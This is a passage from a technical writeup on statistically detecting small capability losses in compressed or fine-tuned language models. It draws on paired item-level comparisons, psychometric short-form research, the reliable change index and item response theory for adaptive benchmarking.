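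### Evidence from 1,707 comparisons

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published item-level results for 1,707 pairs of an original and a compressed model, each compared on one benchmark or part of one. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, and the median net change, in either direction, was 2.2 points. The first median is about five times the second, though in a typical single pair discordance was about four times the net change. In 145 pairs the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a model lost 34 of 198 answers and gained exactly 34 others.

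Most of these results come from hobbyists' compressed models from 2023, and the rest come from one company's later releases, so they are not a representative sample of compressed models. The later models had a much lower median discordance rate (4.8% against 13.7%), but the ratio of discordance to net change was 5.2 in both groups.

Singh's figures also provide a check on the discordance rate of 0.14 assumed in the earlier table of minimum detectable effects. The median for MMLU was 14.0%, but the middle half of the pairs ranged from 9.3% to 25.9%. For MMLU-Pro the median was 5.3%, based on only five pairs. With 560 items, a rate of 5.3% would lower the minimum detectable effect from 4.4 points to 2.7, and a rate of 25.9% would raise it to 6.0. The rate also depends on the answer format. When Kübler and colleagues used a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer, the rate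 for the compressed KV cache was 15.5% instead of 7.2%.

Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% on average and the 4-bit AWQ version 73.7%. Going from GPTQ to AWQ, 9.12% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. The discordance rate was therefore 17.7%, although the average scores differed by only 0.58 points. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons, and neither version was the original model.

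Both methods use a small sample of text, the calibration data, to decide how to round a model's parameters. Singh drew five samples at random from the same collection and gave both methods the same sample each time. In five of the eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Averages over the five samples were more stable. On MMLU, changing the sample moved accuracy by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. This fits the earlier point that adding questions can't remove variation between training runs.

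### Lost and gained answers after fine-tuning

Discordance rates may differ between compression and fine-tuning, because compression is meant to reproduce the original model and fine-tuning deliberately changes it. Harmon and colleagues recorded lost and gained answers for fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks. Their rates include a correction for guessing, which lowers both losses and gains. The table compares three of their cases with the compression results. The benchmarks differ between sources, so small differences between rows mean little.

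| Comparison | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) | Discordance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, run twice | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0 | 1.3% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit version | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.0 | 8.7% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit KV cache | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | 9.0% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two 4-bit versions | 9.1% | 8.5% | −0.6 | 17.7% | Singh |
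| INTELLECT-2, reasoning training | 1.3% | 1.4% | +0.1 | 2.7% | Harmon and colleagues |
| s1.1 7B, reasoning training | 7.7% | 9.1% | +1.4 | 16.8% | Harmon and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction tuning | 8.9% | 8.6% | −0.3 | 17.5% | Harmon and colleagues |

The s1.1 models are perhaps the closest to a typical safety experiment, because their developers fine-tuned finished models on a small dataset. Their discordance rates were 16.8%, 12.5% and 10.1% for the 7B, 14B and 32B models. A rate of 14% is reasonable for planning experiments with light fine-tuning, though it may be too low for small models. Heavier training can produce a much higher rate. A Llama model trained on a large set of mathematics problems lost 28.8% of its answers and gained 4.2%. None of these models was trained to refuse requests, so safety researchers still need to measure the rate on their own models.

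Harmon and colleagues count losses separately because a model that forgets one US president and learns another has the same accuracy but can no longer help a user who asks about the first. Accuracy can also rise in one subject and fall in another. After its reasoning training, s1.1 7B gained 13.1% and lost 5.7% in a group of general knowledge tests, but gained 5.7% and lost 12.1% in a group that the researchers call culture. The culture group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the result suggests a possible pattern but does not establish a general decline in cultural knowledge.

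### Guessing, noise and a rerun of the unchanged model

Many flips could be lucky guesses that later failed, or random variation in a model's answers, so a lost answer is not necessarily a forgotten fact. McNemar's test allows for this. In an unchanged model, random variation produces losses and gains equally often, as the test assumes, and the observed counts already include that variation.

When Kübler and colleagues ran the unchanged Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command, it lost 163 answers and gained 168 because of rounding error, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Changing the software or hardware raised the discordance rate from 1.3% to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Most compressed versions of this model had several times as many flips, so this noise explains only a small part of them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar control, which varies the order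 of the items and the number processed together. Its count of flips also includes changes from one wrong option to another.

Nearly all the flips in the rerun, 328 of 331, came from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model failed 162 of the 2,261 MATH problems it had solved the first time, or 7%, although nothing about it had changed. It also solved 166 that it had previously failed. A researcher who looked only at the lost answers would mistake them for forgetting. Researchers should therefore report lost answers together with gained ones, and preferably with the results of a rerun too.

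The guessing correction of Harmon and colleagues assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of $k$ options at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected share of answers lost by chance is

$$\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

and the expected share gained by chance is the same. For the drop from 65 to 63 on four-option items, that is 4.3 answers each way. Subtracting them leaves 3.7 lost and 1.7 gained, so the net change is still −2 points but the discordance rate falls from 14% to about 5%.

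This correction can be much too large because models often repeat their guesses. Llama-3.1 8B got 62% of the MMLU-Pro items wrong. With ten options per item, the formula predicts that a second run would lose more than 500 correct answers by chance and gain as many, but none of the 12,032 results changed in the actual rerun. The assumption that models guess afresh on each run is more plausible for the experiments of Harmon and colleagues, who let their models choose words partly at random, but that randomness may also have caused some of the flips they counted.

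A change in scoring can also flip answers between right and wrong. Singh found that a different rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output text. Both runs in a capability check therefore need the same scoring settings.

If answers vary from run to run, researchers can ask each question several times before and after fine-tuning. A fall from nine correct answers in ten to one in ten on the same item is much better evidence of a lost ability than a single flip. Kübler and colleagues warn against entering each repetition into McNemar's test as a new item. If a model always gave the same answers, ten repetitions would multiply $b$ and $c$ by ten and make the p-value far smaller without adding any information. Instead, they average the scores for each item, then randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels within items many times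 to see how often chance would produce a drop as large as the observed one.

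## What shortening a test does to the measurement of change

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did. Therapists compare questionnaire scores from before and after treatment to see whether a patient has improved, and they often use a shortened questionnaire to save time. *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research* (Widaman, Little and colleagues, 2011) reports that a 2008 search of the psychological literature for short forms found 5,101 references. Research on these tests explains how a short test can look almost as good as the original but be much worse at detecting change in one person.

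### Reliability and test length

Classical test theory treats each observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$, the average a person would reach over endless repetitions of the test, and a random error $E$. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from real differences between its members:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

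Sijtsma (2012), in *Future of Psychometrics*, shows how reliability depends on length by dividing a test into $K$ interchangeable parts and adding up their scores. Every part measures the same true score, so the variance of the summed true scores is $K^2$ times that of one part. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of $K$. Cutting a test to a fifth of its length therefore leaves 1/25 of the true variance but 1/5 of the error variance. For a test $k$ times as long as the original, this gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown introduced in 1910:

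$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.95, a 20-item version with similar questions has a reliability of $0.19/0.24$, or 0.79. Most researchers would accept that. Widaman and colleagues consider values between 0.70 and 0.80 adequate for research and values above 0.80 generally acceptable.

### How far one person's score has to move

The error variance is the share $1-r$ of the total variance, so the typical distance between a person's observed score and true score is

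$$SEM = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-r}$$

This is the standard error of measurement. A change carries the errors of two scores, so if these are independent, its standard error is $S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2}\,SEM$. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide a patient's change by this quantity to obtain the reliable change index:

$$RC = \frac{x_2-x_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

With the usual threshold of 1.96, a change counts as reliable only if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_X\sqrt{1-r}$. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the group's scores on each test.

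| | 100 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Standard error of a change | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Change needed for significance | 0.62 | 1.27 |
| True change detected with 80% power | 0.89 | 1.81 |

Reliability drops by only 0.16, but the change needed in one person doubles, from about 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations.

In Jacobson and Truax's example, a questionnaire has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, so the standard error of a change is 4.74. A patient who moves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16 and has clearly changed. A gain of nine points would have fallen just short of the threshold. They also applied the index to 30 couples in marital therapy, using a questionnaire on which a change had to reach about ten points to count as reliable. One couple's score rose from 74 to 124, while another's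 rose from 90.5 to 97, which could easily be measurement error.

According to *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the original 1984 index left out the $\sqrt{2}$, and Christensen and Mendoza corrected it two years later. Without that factor, about 17% of unchanged patients would appear to have changed. Researchers make the same mistake in a capability check if they put an error bar on the score after fine-tuning but treat the score from before as exact.

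### Good rankings and undetected changes

Suppose people's scores on the 100-item test have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of measurement is then 3.4 points with 100 items and 7.5 points with 20. If two people's true scores are 30 points apart, the 20-item test will put them in the right order 99.8% of the time. But if one person's true score drops by five points, it will show a significant change only about 8% of the time. The short test ranks a varied group well because the people in it differ by far more than the measurement error, but a change in one person's score may be smaller than that error.

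Reliability therefore depends on the group as well as on the test. If the group's true scores had a standard deviation of only five points, the reliability of the same 20 items would be 0.31, although each person's score would be as precise as before. A model and its fine-tuned version usually have similar true scores, like the people in this group, so a benchmark's success at ranking very different models is weak evidence that it can detect a small loss in one of them.

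Developers of short forms often rely on the correlation between short and long scores. Many of them give people the full test once and calculate both scores from the same answers, so each answer on the short form contributes its error to both. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* describes how this shared error inflates the correlation, and uses a correction that Levy devised. With interchangeable items the size of the effect is easy to calculate:

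$$\rho_{\text{same answers}} = \sqrt{\frac{r_{20}}{r_{100}}} = 0.91, \qquad \rho_{\text{separate answers}} = \sqrt{r_{20}\,r_{100}} = 0.87$$

Even the lower figure sounds reassuring, though the short test needs twice as large a change.

*Updating the Aesthetic Fluency Scale*, a study in the psychology of art, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a 10-item form and the 36-item original across 2,480 people. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.96 for the long form and 0.84 for the short one. With these values, the reliable change formula gives a threshold of 0.55 standard deviations for the long form and 1.11 for the short one. *Development and validation of a short form* recommends 12 items from Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, as a reliable and valid alternative to the full test. The correlation was 0.94 and alpha was 0.80. These results support using the 12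 items to compare children with one another, but one child's score would have to move by 1.24 standard deviations to show a reliable change.

### What researchers found when they examined short forms

*On the Sins of Short-Form Development* (Smith, McCarthy and Anderson, 2000) lists two general and nine specific faults in how short forms are made. Smith and his colleagues accept short forms but want developers to meet high standards of validity, the evidence that a test measures what it should. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* cites three of their demands, which are that developers use an independent sample to show that the short form overlaps enough with the full form, that its items group together in the same way, and that it is valid. The paper argues in reply that separate testing would probably give similar results, since fatigue and boredom affect long tests more than short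 ones. This may be true of bias, but being well rested does not remove the random error that comes from giving only 20 answers.

Some developers set stricter conditions. *A Validated WISC-V Short-Form to Estimate Intellectual Functioning in Very Preterm Children* required a reliability of at least 0.90, a corrected correlation of at least 0.82, and at least 81% of estimates within seven IQ points of the full score. These conditions apply to estimates of a child's IQ at one time. With a reliability of 0.90 and the usual standard deviation of 15, a child's score would still have to change by 13 points for the change to count as reliable.

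*On the shortcomings of shortened tests* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2013) reviewed shortened tests in six psychological journals from 2005 to 2010. *Short Versus Long Scales in Clinical Assessment* (Kemper and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the review's results, that cutting 137 subtests by about 40% to 60% lowered alpha from 0.84 to 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.72 for a test cut in half, so the developers probably kept better items than random selection would have. Even so, the smallest change in one person that can be distinguished from measurement error rises from 1.11 to 1.33 standard deviations.

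*Shortening the S-STAI* (2013) compared 12 shortened versions of an anxiety questionnaire with the 20-item original, using the answers of 377 patients and 375 family members. Shortening had a small effect on reliability and a large effect on the precision of individual scores. Its effect on judgements about individual change was ambiguous. The paper concludes that the short versions are acceptable for research but may be unsuitable for clinical decisions.

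Clinicians prefer tests of at most about 15 items, but simulations of patients in *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2014) showed that wrong conclusions about a patient's change become more likely as tests get shorter. Kruyen and colleagues used these results to set minimum numbers of items. Sijtsma reports power figures from a related simulation that he and Emons published in 2011, with five answer options per item and a one-sided 5% test for improvement. For a medium change of half a standard deviation, power was 39% with five items and 58% with ten. For a small change of a quarter of a standard deviation, power was 19% with five items and still only 37% with 20. For a large change of one standard deviation, power was above 70% at every length. The reliable change formula gives lower power for a medium change, about 20% on a ten-item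 test with a reliability of 0.81. The simulated figures therefore depend on the choice of items and the definition of a standard deviation, and another test might do worse.

Differences between a short test and a long one can be wrongly attributed to length. Kemper and colleagues compared two questionnaires on obsessive-compulsive symptoms, one with 18 items and one with 55, in 320 patients and 182 healthy people. The patients' two scores correlated at 0.88, but the 95% interval around one patient's score covered 31% of the scale on the short questionnaire and 10% on the long one. A randomly chosen patient had a 69% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen healthy person on the short questionnaire and a 94% chance on the long one. The short questionnaire's reliability was 0.81 and the long one's was 0.98. Shortening the long questionnaire to 18 similar items should have left a reliability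 of 0.94, so most of the gap in reliability must come from differences between the items.

### Where short tests are good enough

Errors in individual scores matter much less when researchers want an average. In the example where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of one person's change is 10.6 points with 20 items and 4.7 with 100. If 100 patients receive a treatment and their true changes vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the standard error of their average change is 1.3 points with 20 items and 0.9 with 100. Using five times as many questions reduces this error by only about a third, because the patients' true changes still vary however long the test is.

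A short test can detect a very large change in one person. With 20 items, a true improvement of 30 points would be significant 81% of the time. Short tests are also useful for screening, when anyone whose result suggests a problem then gets a longer assessment. Kemper and colleagues note that shorter tests are easier on patients with cancer or brain damage, and may persuade more people to take part in surveys. They also cite a study in which shortened personality questionnaires predicted people's later lives about as well as the originals. Safety researchers could screen fine-tuned models in the same way, discarding the badly damaged ones after 100 items and running the full benchmark on the rest.

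### Differences between people and models

Sijtsma notes that people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which can make a test look more reliable than it is. People may also improve through practice, and *Reliable change and the reliable change index* discusses the long debate over how to allow for this. Answering questions does not change a model's parameters, so a model can take the same test repeatedly without remembering it. However, fine-tuning on the test questions or close copies of them can raise the second score much as practice does.

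Researchers can therefore measure a model's random error directly by rerunning the unchanged model. Psychologists have to infer a person's error from the scores of a group, because nobody can take the same test a thousand times in the same state of mind. Models can also take tests that are too long for any patient, such as the full MMLU, which many models have completed.

The reliable change index is poorly suited to capability checks, although its logic still applies. It requires a group's standard deviation, and models have no natural group from which to calculate one. It also assumes that measurement errors before and after fine-tuning are independent. When reliability is estimated with Cronbach's alpha, a test-taker's unusual knowledge of a particular item counts as error, but the paired standard error removes most of this when both tests use the same items.

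Averages over many models are less trustworthy than averages over many patients if every model answers the same few items. Suppose a safety method makes models worse at chemistry, and the 100 chosen items include almost no chemistry questions. Testing 50 more models on those items will make the average look more precise but will not reveal the damage. Researchers who draw a different random subsample for each model, and use it both before and after fine-tuning, can also average out the error that comes from the choice of items.

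Short tests also exaggerate the scores of whoever comes out on top. Jacobson and Truax give a formula that estimates a true score by moving the observed score towards the group mean $M$:

$$\widehat{T} = r\,X + (1-r)\,M$$

Someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean can expect to score lower on a second test even if their ability hasn't changed, by 0.10 standard deviations if the test's reliability is 0.95 and by 0.42 if it is 0.79. The same happens when researchers fine-tune a model, test ten checkpoints on 100 items and keep the one with the highest score. That score probably includes some luck, which can hide a real loss. They can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint and the original model on new items.

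## Item response theory and what each question reveals

The calculations so far have treated the questions in a test as interchangeable. But a slightly weakened model will still answer very easy questions correctly and very hard ones wrongly, so neither kind provides much evidence of the loss. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, models how the chance of a right answer to each question changes with ability. Researchers can use it to find the questions most likely to show a loss.

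### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model assigns each test-taker an ability $\theta$, which nobody can observe directly, and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability of a right answer is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

A question's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, which is always positive, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Researchers estimate both from the past answers of a group of models, called the source models. Ability and difficulty share a scale with no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the source models' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

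Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's ability from 1.0 to 0.7, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The effect on a single item depends heavily on its difficulty:

| Item difficulty | Chance of a right answer before | Chance after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 0.6 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 38.9% | 11.1 points |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |

The one-parameter version of the model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, and the four-parameter version also adds a maximum below 100%. On a four-option item with a guessing floor of 25%, the loss of 11.1 points in the example would shrink to 8.3.

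### Item information and the error of an ability estimate

To estimate ability from an answer, one has to work backwards along the curve. The slope of the curve is $a_jP_j(1-P_j)$, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is $P_j(1-P_j)$. Dividing the answer's random error by the slope converts it into an error on the ability scale, with a variance of

$$\frac{P_j(1-P_j)}{[a_jP_j(1-P_j)]^2} = \frac{1}{a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)}$$

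The reciprocal of this variance is the item's information:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,[1-P_j(\theta)]$$

An item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and doubling the item's discrimination quadruples that maximum. For a model with an ability of 1.0, the item of difficulty 1 gives 0.56 units of information, and the other two items in the table give 0.024 each. It would take 23 of the easy items to give as much information as one well-matched item.

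If answers are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

A hundred items that all match the model's ability have a total information of 56, which gives a standard error of 0.13. A capability check needs two estimates, so the standard error of the change is 0.19. The fall of 0.3 is only 1.6 standard errors, so a one-sided 5% test would detect it 48% of the time. The test would need about 245 perfectly matched items to reach 80% power. If the hundred items were divided equally among the three difficulties in the table, the power would drop to about 24%.

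These figures assume that the two versions' answers are independent once their abilities are known. This implies that one version would be right and the other wrong on 50% of the matched items. The rate is usually lower for a fine-tuned model and its parent. If it were 25%, a paired test of accuracy would detect the same 11-point loss about 73% of the time.

### Choosing questions during the test

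Researchers don't know a model's ability in advance, so they can't start with a perfectly matched set of items. Adaptive testing instead chooses each item based on the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, using the published answers of 102 language models.

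Every new model's test begins with the same item. After each answer, a program estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that ability. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The program stops after a fixed number of items and reports the last ability estimate.

Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during pretraining. They compared it with random items scored by accuracy, and with random items scored by estimated ability. The results for 100 items per benchmark were:

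| Method | Rank distance (lower is better) | Total variation (lower is better) | Correlation with training progress (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random items, ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Rank distance measures how well a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark for the same kind of ability. Most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy. Total variation adds up the ups and downs between successive checkpoints and divides the sum by the overall change during training. It fell mainly because items were chosen adaptively.

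The smoother curves are promising for capability checks, which also compare closely related versions of one model. In the last 30% of one model's pretraining, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around one level, while estimated ability on 500 adaptive items kept rising. But smoothness is an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because a test that missed a real but brief drop would also produce a smooth curve. Total variation can also become very large when a model hardly improves, because the divisor is then close to zero. This may explain why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice the 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random items.

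An adaptive test can also stop once its standard error is small enough. To reach a fixed precision, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

The advantage over random items can disappear quickly if the aim is to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested adaptive selection on eight safety benchmarks. With about ten items, its error was 18% to 34% lower than that of random items on three of the benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. (*tinyBenchmarks* also uses item response theory, but gives every model the same 100 items.)

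### Items chosen for the original model

A researcher could run an adaptive test on the original model and then give the fine-tuned model the same items. If the two-parameter model is correct, these items remain suitable after a small loss. In the example, a fall in ability from 1.0 to 0.7 reduces the information from a matched item by only 5%. A fall to 0 reduces it by 40%, and a fall to −1 by 82%. At −1, accuracy on those items has dropped from 50% to 5%, so the loss would be obvious, but the estimate of its size would be imprecise. A researcher who needs to know the size should add easier items.

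Running a new adaptive test on the fine-tuned model keeps the items well matched to its ability, but the original and fine-tuned models may then answer different questions. If they do, the comparison loses the benefit of pairing and depends entirely on the estimated item properties. A compromise is to give both models every item that either adaptive test selected.

Sometimes a benchmark has too few suitable items for either version. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-parameter model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. The exact values are uncertain with only 12 source models, but the gap is large. For a model with an ability of 3.0, a hundred items of difficulty 1.0 and discrimination 1.5 would give a standard error of 0.31, compared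 with 0.13 if the items' difficulty matched the model's ability.

Hofmann and colleagues describe a related limit. Items that no source model solved all get about the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger new model soon reaches questions that the program can't rank by difficulty. They recommend refitting the item properties as new models appear. They excluded fine-tuned models from their source models because clusters of near-identical models could distort the fit. They suggest that the method could be useful after pretraining but did not test it there. Fine-tuning may also change the item properties, which would undermine the comparison even if the items were well matched.

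### Whether one ability is enough

The two-parameter model assumes that a single number, ability, summarises everything about a test-taker that affects its answers. A test-taker with higher ability must then have a better chance on every item. Zhou and colleagues write that this assumption generally holds for language model benchmarks, and cite earlier work in support. More recent evidence suggests that whether it holds depends on the benchmark.

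In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) examined the MMLU results of about 6,500 models, one subject at a time. In high school psychology, the strongest underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in answers and was 12.7 times as strong as the next. In abstract algebra, the strongest dimension accounted for only 26% and was 1.7 times as strong as the next. An ability estimate is therefore easier to interpret in psychology than in algebra.

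Combining several benchmarks makes the problem worse. Hofmann and colleagues first estimated a single ability for each model across all six of their benchmarks. During pretraining, Amber-6.7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell while its estimated ability rose. The fit had given most weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. A capability check that estimates one overall ability could hide a loss from fine-tuning in the same way. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this by fitting each benchmark separately, and they found no consistent improvement from adding more dimensions within a benchmark.

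Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across their safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single "safety ability" score could therefore rise only because a model had begun refusing more requests of every kind.

### Whether answers are independent given ability

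Item response theory assumes that, once ability is known, a right answer on one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Language models don't remember one question when they answer another, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that dependence can have other causes. Two items may both rely on a factor that the ability estimate leaves out.

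Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found such a factor in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They extended the one-parameter item response model by placing language models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a shorter distance means a better chance of success. Within several tasks, items with the same correct answer were grouped together on the map. On a task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong, while another had the opposite results.

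These two models have accuracies of 49% and 51%, so a test that measures a single ability would probably rate them as nearly equal, although they differ on every item. If fine-tuning changed a model's preferred answer from "Yes" to "No", the model's ability estimate might hardly change. The reported standard error would also be far too small, as with any cluster of related items.

Two other models in the study, called Phi and DeepSeek for short, differed by only 14 right answers in total but disagreed on 2,158 items. The clustering by correct answer is stronger evidence against a single ability than the number of disagreements, because independent answers would also produce many disagreements. When Luo and colleagues removed the clustering's estimated contribution from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. They don't claim that the adjusted ranking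 is the right one. In a separate experiment with 17 or 18 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one they obtained by scoring the full text of the options.

The scoring method also affects the clustering. In that experiment, with the same prompt, items clustered more strongly by correct answer when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters than when they compared those of the full option texts.

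### Whether item properties are stable

An accurate ability estimate depends on accurate estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination. Testing the same model repeatedly does little to improve those item estimates, because it adds no new source models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in item properties shrink with the square root of the number of source models, while errors in ability shrink with the square root of the number of items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions. It found that classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few source models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

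Discrimination is especially hard to estimate, and choosing the items with the highest estimates makes the error worse because some of them are high by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 models in half and used the first half to choose the 25 most discriminating items. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

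Even the corrected figures matter for a capability check. If the hundred matched items in the example had only 68% of their supposed discrimination, the standard error of each ability estimate would be 0.20 instead of 0.13, and the power to detect the fall of 0.3 would drop from 48% to about 29%.

Item properties can also change when the wording changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested more than 100 models on translated versions of two benchmarks. For school mathematics problems in 11 languages, agreement between languages on the order of the items was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then selected the most informative half of the items in a translated MMLU and used them to rank models that had been left out of the fit. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.83 when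 selection used both properties and 0.93 when it used difficulty alone. Adaptive tests rely heavily on discrimination, the less stable property, because information depends on its square. These results are only indirect evidence about capability checks, since fine-tuning changes the model rather than the test.

Wrong answer keys create another difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items its method flagged most strongly, 95% had a wrong key, according to an AI model that combined several strong models' opinions. Stronger models are more likely to be marked wrong on these items. The two-parameter model cannot represent a curve that falls with ability, so it fits such items with low discrimination or high difficulty instead. In a capability check, a weakened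 model could gain points on them, which would hide part of its loss.

### Models fitted to answer probabilities

A right-or-wrong score discards some information about a model. If the probability a model assigns to each option is available, researchers can distinguish a model that assigns 95% to the correct option from one that assigns it 40% and still ranks it first. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter model to both kinds of data by treating $P_j(\theta)$ as the expected value of either the probability or the right-or-wrong score. In their simulations, probabilities gave more precise estimates of ability from the same number of items because they varied less than single answers.

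The simulations also assumed that probabilities and right-or-wrong scores have the same expected value, which did not hold in real data. For the 22 models with both kinds of MMLU results, taken from two leaderboards, right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the gap seems to come from the scoring, since a model that assigns a 60% probability to the correct option receives 0.6 under one method and 1 under the other. A researcher who used probabilities before fine-tuning and right-or-wrong scores afterwards might therefore miss a real loss. Probabilities are also unavailable for some commercial models and hard to use for models that reason at length before they answer.

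### A change in ability and a change in accuracy

The same fall in ability can produce very different changes in accuracy. The expected change on a benchmark of $n$ items is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[P_j(\theta_{\text{after}})-P_j(\theta_{\text{before}})\right]$$

When ability falls from 1.0 to 0.7, accuracy drops by 11.1 points on a benchmark whose items all have difficulty 1, and by 0.6 points on one whose items all have difficulty −2. On a benchmark with items divided equally among difficulties of −2, 1 and 4, it drops by 4.0 points. If a check allowed a drop of up to two points, a model with this loss of ability would pass on the benchmark with only difficulty −2 items and fail on the other two.

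Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 benchmarks. In ten of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. Some benchmarks also have wide gaps in difficulty with no items. Sun and colleagues proved that no test is guaranteed to detect an improvement more often than the test's false-alarm rate if the improvement is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap. This holds however many times the model answers each item, and the same reasoning applies to losses. The two-parameter model rules out such local changes, because it predicts that a fall in ability lowers the chance of success on every item.

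Accuracy and estimated ability can even move in opposite directions. With fixed item properties, the best-fitting ability satisfies

$$\sum_j a_ju_j = \sum_j a_jP_j(\hat\theta)$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Suppose a model drops from 65 right answers to 63 by losing eight and gaining six. If the lost answers were on items with a discrimination of 0.5 and the gained ones on items with 1.5, the weighted total rises by $6 \times 1.5 - 8 \times 0.5 = 5$. The model's estimated ability goes up although its accuracy went down by two points.

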